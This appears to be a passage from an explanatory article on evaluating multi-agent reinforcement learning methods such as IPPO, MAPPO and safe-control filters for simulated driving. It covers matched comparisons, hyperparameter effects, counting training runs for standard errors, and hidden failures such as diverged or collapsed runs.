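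The method also worked well when traffic changed. After training with 30 cars in Intersection, it succeeded 95.5% of the time with 20 cars and 94% with 40. Narrower lanes reduced its success rate to 90%, partly because some cars got stuck while changing lanes. In separate navigation tasks, it achieved both high success rates and high rewards compared with MAPPO-Lagrangian and two other safe-control methods.

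Ahmad and colleagues prove that a car which starts in a safe state and always satisfies the barrier conditions remains safe. Unlike a limit on average cost, this guarantee covers every moment of training and use. But it depends on a correct model, and theirs only approximates the simulator's physics. It also requires that a permitted action always exists, which depends on what the other drivers do. If the car 12 metres ahead is approaching at 8 metres per second instead of stopped, the condition in the earlier example becomes $v \le 5 - 8$, and the filtered car would have to reverse at 3 metres per second or more. Every car in the MetaDrive tests had the same filter, so the success rates do not show how often an unfiltered stranger would leave a car with no safe action.

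## How should the baselines be compared fairly?

The barrier method differs from IPPO in so many ways that their scores can show which one drives better but not why. To measure what a critic or a reward contributes, researchers have to change only that component. They also need enough training runs to tell a real difference from chance.

### One change at a time

A simple matched design is to train IPPO and MAPPO twice each, once on individual rewards and once on a team reward, keeping the PPO settings, network size, parameter sharing, amount of training and tuning effort the same throughout.

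| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| IPPO and MAPPO, both on individual rewards | The critic's input |
| IPPO and MAPPO, both on a team reward | The critic's input |
| IPPO on individual rewards and IPPO on a team reward | The reward |
| MAPPO on individual rewards and MAPPO on a team reward | The reward |
| IPPO on individual rewards and MAPPO on a team reward | Neither |

The last pair is the most tempting, because it compares each algorithm in its most familiar form. Suppose the four versions had these success rates (the numbers are invented):

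| | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 70% | 40% |
| MAPPO | 72% | 60% |

A study that ran only IPPO on individual rewards and MAPPO on a team reward would find MAPPO 10 points worse, and readers might blame the centralised critic when the cause is the team reward. The critic improves results by 20 points with a team reward and by 2 points with individual rewards, a difference that no single pair of results could show.

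All four versions need to be scored on the same metric, such as the success rate or the agents' original rewards, because their training rewards have different scales. This problem affects Pant and Yu's estimate of the share of return that depends on partners' payoffs, which compares returns under integrated and private reward. In their collective action games, this share grew with the number of agents $n$, roughly as $1 - 1/n$. But if the integrated score added the partners' payoffs at nearly full weight, agents that behaved identically under both rewards would produce the same pattern. The share may therefore partly reflect the scoring rather than a change in behaviour.

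Network size is hard to match exactly, because a centralised critic has more inputs. If each car supplies 100 numbers and the critic's first layer has 256 units, that layer needs 25,600 weights for one car and 1,024,000 for 40. The policy networks can still be identical. Running IPPO again with a larger critic would show whether the extra weights alone affect the results.

### Settings that move PPO scores

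Yu and colleagues found five settings that strongly affect MAPPO's performance.

| Setting | Measured effect | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Value normalisation, which rescales the critic's targets | Critical in a navigation task with returns from below −200 to 0; never harmful | Use it |
| Critic's input | Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially with many agents | Combine global information with the agent's own features, and avoid duplicates |
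| Reuse of each batch | On StarCraft maps, 15 passes gave worse policies than 5 or 10; splitting the batch into four parts left all the selected maps unsolved | Use at most 10 passes on hard tasks, and avoid splitting |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final scores; 0.2 or more often gave lower ones | Stay below 0.2 |
| Batch size | Final performance was poor below a critical size; larger batches could waste data | Start large, then tune |

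They suggest that fewer passes and tighter clipping help by limiting non-stationarity. All their tasks were cooperative and had discrete actions, so the best values may differ for cars that steer continuously.

The best values also depend on the algorithm. *JointPPO* (2024) applies PPO to a team's joint policy. With five passes over each batch, its final win rate was 90.0% at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 73.1% at $\epsilon = 0.2$. With 15 passes, the rates were 96.9% and 88.1%. The win rate varied by up to 24 points across these settings, and extra passes helped this algorithm although they hurt MAPPO.

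The critic's input can matter even more. A 2024 blog post, *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, reran several versions on five StarCraft maps, and the table gives their win rates (%).

| Critic's input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 27m_vs_30m | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own observation (IPPO) | 84 | 88 | 98 | 75 | 87 |
| Global state only (plain MAPPO) | 53 | 26 | 3 | 95 | 93 |
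| Global state and agent's own features | 85 | 89 | 100 | 94 | 90 |
| Global state and a fixed random vector for each agent | 87 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

On the corridor map, MAPPO loses to IPPO by 95 points or beats it by 2, depending on the version of MAPPO. The difference between versions may explain the 0% that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cited for MAPPO on that map in 2020. Plain MAPPO adds information to IPPO's critic but also removes the agent's own features, so the version that keeps them is a fairer test of global information. That version beats IPPO by 1 to 3 points on four maps and by 19 on the fifth.

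The random vector's success is harder to explain. The vector only labels each agent, and with a team reward every agent has the same expected return from a given state. The post suggests that separate estimates make the policies more varied or average out errors, but tests neither idea. It also does not report the number of training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

Parameter sharing had a similarly large effect in Yu and colleagues' tests. Over six seeds, MAPPO's median win rate on MMM2 was 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without. On 6h_vs_8z, the rates were 88.3% and 11.4%. On an easy map, however, both versions won at least 99% of games.

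Even the handling of dead agents affected results. When a unit dies, its own features become zero but the rest of the critic's input does not, and such inputs make up only about a fifth of the data. Yu and colleagues got better results when they replaced the whole input with zeros and the agent's number. A similar choice arises in traffic simulations whenever a car crashes or arrives, so papers should describe what the critic receives afterwards.

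### Tuning every method equally

Using identical settings for every method favours the method they suit best. Giving each method the same number of attempts to find good settings is fairer. Yu and colleagues searched equally large sets of options for MAPPO, IPPO and their competitors.

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. For each family of tasks, they tried every combination of settings on one task with three seeds. They then used each algorithm's best combination for the whole family, with five seeds. Tuning on one task per family saves compute, but an algorithm may perform worse on the other tasks if the chosen one needs unusual settings.

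They also trained on-policy methods such as PPO for ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, which reuse old data. The right ratio depends on how slow or risky it is to collect experience. In a fast simulator, extra steps take little time, so ten times as many is reasonable. For robots that crash as they learn, equal steps are the better test. In MetaDrive, independent TD3 led IPPO after about a million steps each, but that doesn't show that IPPO would still be behind after ten million.

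In the benchmark, IPPO and MAPPO differ mainly in the critic, as do the older, related algorithms IA2C and MAA2C. All four train on the same team reward. The table gives their highest average returns.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | IA2C | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, two robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 32.5 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

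In the small warehouse, the centralised critic made almost no difference with two robots but helped both learners with four robots, which can block one another in narrow passages. On the corridor task, it halved one learner's return and barely affected the other's. Even a well-matched comparison of a learner with and without the critic therefore measures the critic's effect only for that learner and task.

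Pant and Yu used default settings, which make their study easy to repeat but may put some methods at a disadvantage. Training length also affects the results. In their game based on the Apache project, MADDPG and its variant MATD3, trained on private rewards, averaged about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after a million.

### Eight runs or 160 episodes?

The driving results of Zhang and colleagues show why the number of runs matters. They trained each method eight times and tested each run on 20 episodes. In Intersection, CoPO's success rate was 75.20% and IPPO's was 69.96%, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation (12.99 points for CoPO and 15.21 for IPPO).

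If all 160 episodes per method were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{15.21^2 + 12.99^2}{160}} = 1.58$$

and the gap would be 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence that CoPO is better. But the 20 episodes from one run all test the same policy. If that policy has learned to cut in at the junction, it will do so in all 20. In the extreme case where all the variation lies between runs, each run supplies only one independent result. Dividing by 8 instead of 160 then gives a standard error of 7.07, and the gap is only 0.7 standard errors.

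The truth probably lies in between. If $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{(15.21^2 + 12.99^2)\left(\frac{\rho}{8} + \frac{1-\rho}{160}\right)}$$

| Share of variance between runs | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.58 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2.69 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.12 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 7.07 | 0.7 |

A gap usually has to exceed about two standard errors to count as reliable, so CoPO's lead becomes doubtful once a tenth of the variance lies between runs. Zhang and colleagues don't report this share, or whether the standard deviations describe single episodes or the averages of the eight runs. If they describe the averages, 0.7 is the right figure.

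The training run is the right unit of analysis because the claim is about the algorithm, and someone who trains CoPO again will get a new policy. Only differences between runs indicate how much that policy might vary. More test episodes would measure the eight existing policies more precisely, but they wouldn't measure the variation between runs. In the worst case, a gap of this size would need about 58 runs per method to reach two standard errors.

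COIN's lead is more secure. Even if all the variation lies between runs, its success rate in Intersection is 2.3 standard errors above CoPO's, and its collision rate is 4.1 standard errors below. Zhang and colleagues report much stronger evidence, with *p*-values below $1.67 \times 10^{-15}$ for all 18 of their paired tests against CoPO and TraCo. With eight pairs of runs, a value that small would require an average difference almost 300 times its standard error, so the tests almost certainly used a smaller unit than the run.

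Papers could settle such doubts by reporting the average score of each run. Readers could then calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the eight averages by $\sqrt{8}$, without guessing $\rho$. Scores for every episode, labelled by run and test seed, would be even better, because readers could also tell how much of the variation in scores comes from unreliable training and how much from unpredictable traffic.

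### A standard protocol and its limits

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Published scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed even when the game version and training time matched. Results could also depend on which maps were chosen. In an earlier study's data, QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps, but its lead disappeared when Gorsane and colleagues kept only six of them, a typical number for a paper.

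They recommend ten training runs per method, equal computing budgets for tuning, and a fixed set of tasks chosen by the benchmark's designers. Rescaling every task's returns to run from 0 to 1 stops a task with large payoffs from dominating the average, as the Apache game does in Coopetition-Gym. Each method's rescaled results form a table with one row per run and one column per task. The bootstrap then gives confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing runs at random from the table and recalculating the average.

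In one protocol, the final score comes from retesting the best policy found in training on 320 new episodes. Papoudakis and colleagues instead report the highest average from 41 evaluations during training. Some of those peaks are due to luck, so their method tends to overstate performance, especially for algorithms with erratic scores. Retesting on new episodes removes the part of this overstatement that comes from lucky test episodes.

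Gorsane and colleagues designed the protocol for cooperative tasks, where a single return describes the whole team. In a mixed-motive setting, researchers would need a separate table for each agent or type of agent. The recommended average, the interquartile mean, is also a poor guide to safety because it discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. If one run in eight produces a dangerous driver, the scores from those runs may be discarded.

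### Failures that an average hides

Pant and Yu's benchmark contains several failures that a table of mean scores would not show. In the Apache game, training broke down for MADDPG and its variants MATD3 and M3DDPG, whose policies give one definite action for each observation. Their returns became NaN ("not a number", an undefined result) in all 78 runs with integrated or cooperative reward, but in only four of 39 with private reward.

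The reward seemed to cause the instability, so Pant and Yu ran 135 shorter tests that varied the reward and the critic's learning rate. All 135 failed at step 120, including those with private reward and a learning rate a hundred times lower than usual. The instability therefore does not depend on the reward alone. Pant and Yu suggest that the main runs collected more data before their first update, which let most agents with private reward avoid the instability.

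They mark undefined results with a cross and leave them out of their rankings. This is better than averaging the remaining runs without saying so, but a method that always fails in one game can still rank well overall if that game is left out of its ranking.

They also report the share of recorded training returns that are finite numbers. It was 100% in 8,615 of the 8,683 runs with recorded curves. The other 68 runs were mostly in a few combinations of algorithm and game, so the overall figure understates the failure rate of the affected methods. The software marked every run as a "success" because it checked only that training had reached its last step.

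Some failures produce normal-looking results. In an extended version of the Samsung and Sony game, each agent also chooses how much of the jointly created value to take for itself. Under most conditions, IPPO's policies lost their randomness and settled on taking nothing, while independent SAC often learned to take some. IPPO's final behaviour alone looks like restraint, but the agents may have stopped exploring.

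PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, is meant to prevent such a collapse. Pant and Yu tried four sizes of bonus, up to 20 times the default, and most runs still collapsed at every size. They conclude that the collapse is a structural feature of IPPO in this game. Their test rules out a weak bonus as the explanation, but they did not vary the clipping range or the number of passes over each batch of data, which also affect how quickly a policy settles.

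An average can also describe a result that no run produced. In a game about a digital platform, the returns of MADDPG and MATD3 fell into two groups, one around 3,000 and the other above 40,000, with nothing in between. A statistical test for multiple peaks supported this split for both algorithms. M3DDPG's returns looked similar, but the test did not confirm a split, so Pant and Yu did not claim one. They pooled runs with different rewards to get enough data, so the differences in reward may have helped to separate the groups. A plot with one point per run, coloured by reward, would make this easy to check.

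### A checklist for reading a results table

- Find out whether the critic, the reward or both differ between two methods.
- Check that the methods use the same learner, parameter sharing and amount of training. For a centralised critic, look up its exact input.
- Compare how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and on which tasks.
- Count training runs rather than test episodes, and look for the spread between run averages.
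- Look for runs that diverged or collapsed, and check whether the averages include them.
- Read the collision rate beside the success rate, and check whether it counts cars, episodes or time.
- Look for each agent's return under its original reward, even if the agents trained on a shared one.
- Look for a measure of inequality, such as the lowest agent's return or the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same. Two cars that always earn 3 and 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and two that take turns have 0, although both pairs average 2. The coefficient can mislead when some returns are negative, as they often are after crashes.
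- Check whether the agents met unfamiliar partners. Eight training runs already provide 28 pairs of separately trained policies, so researchers can test this without any further training.
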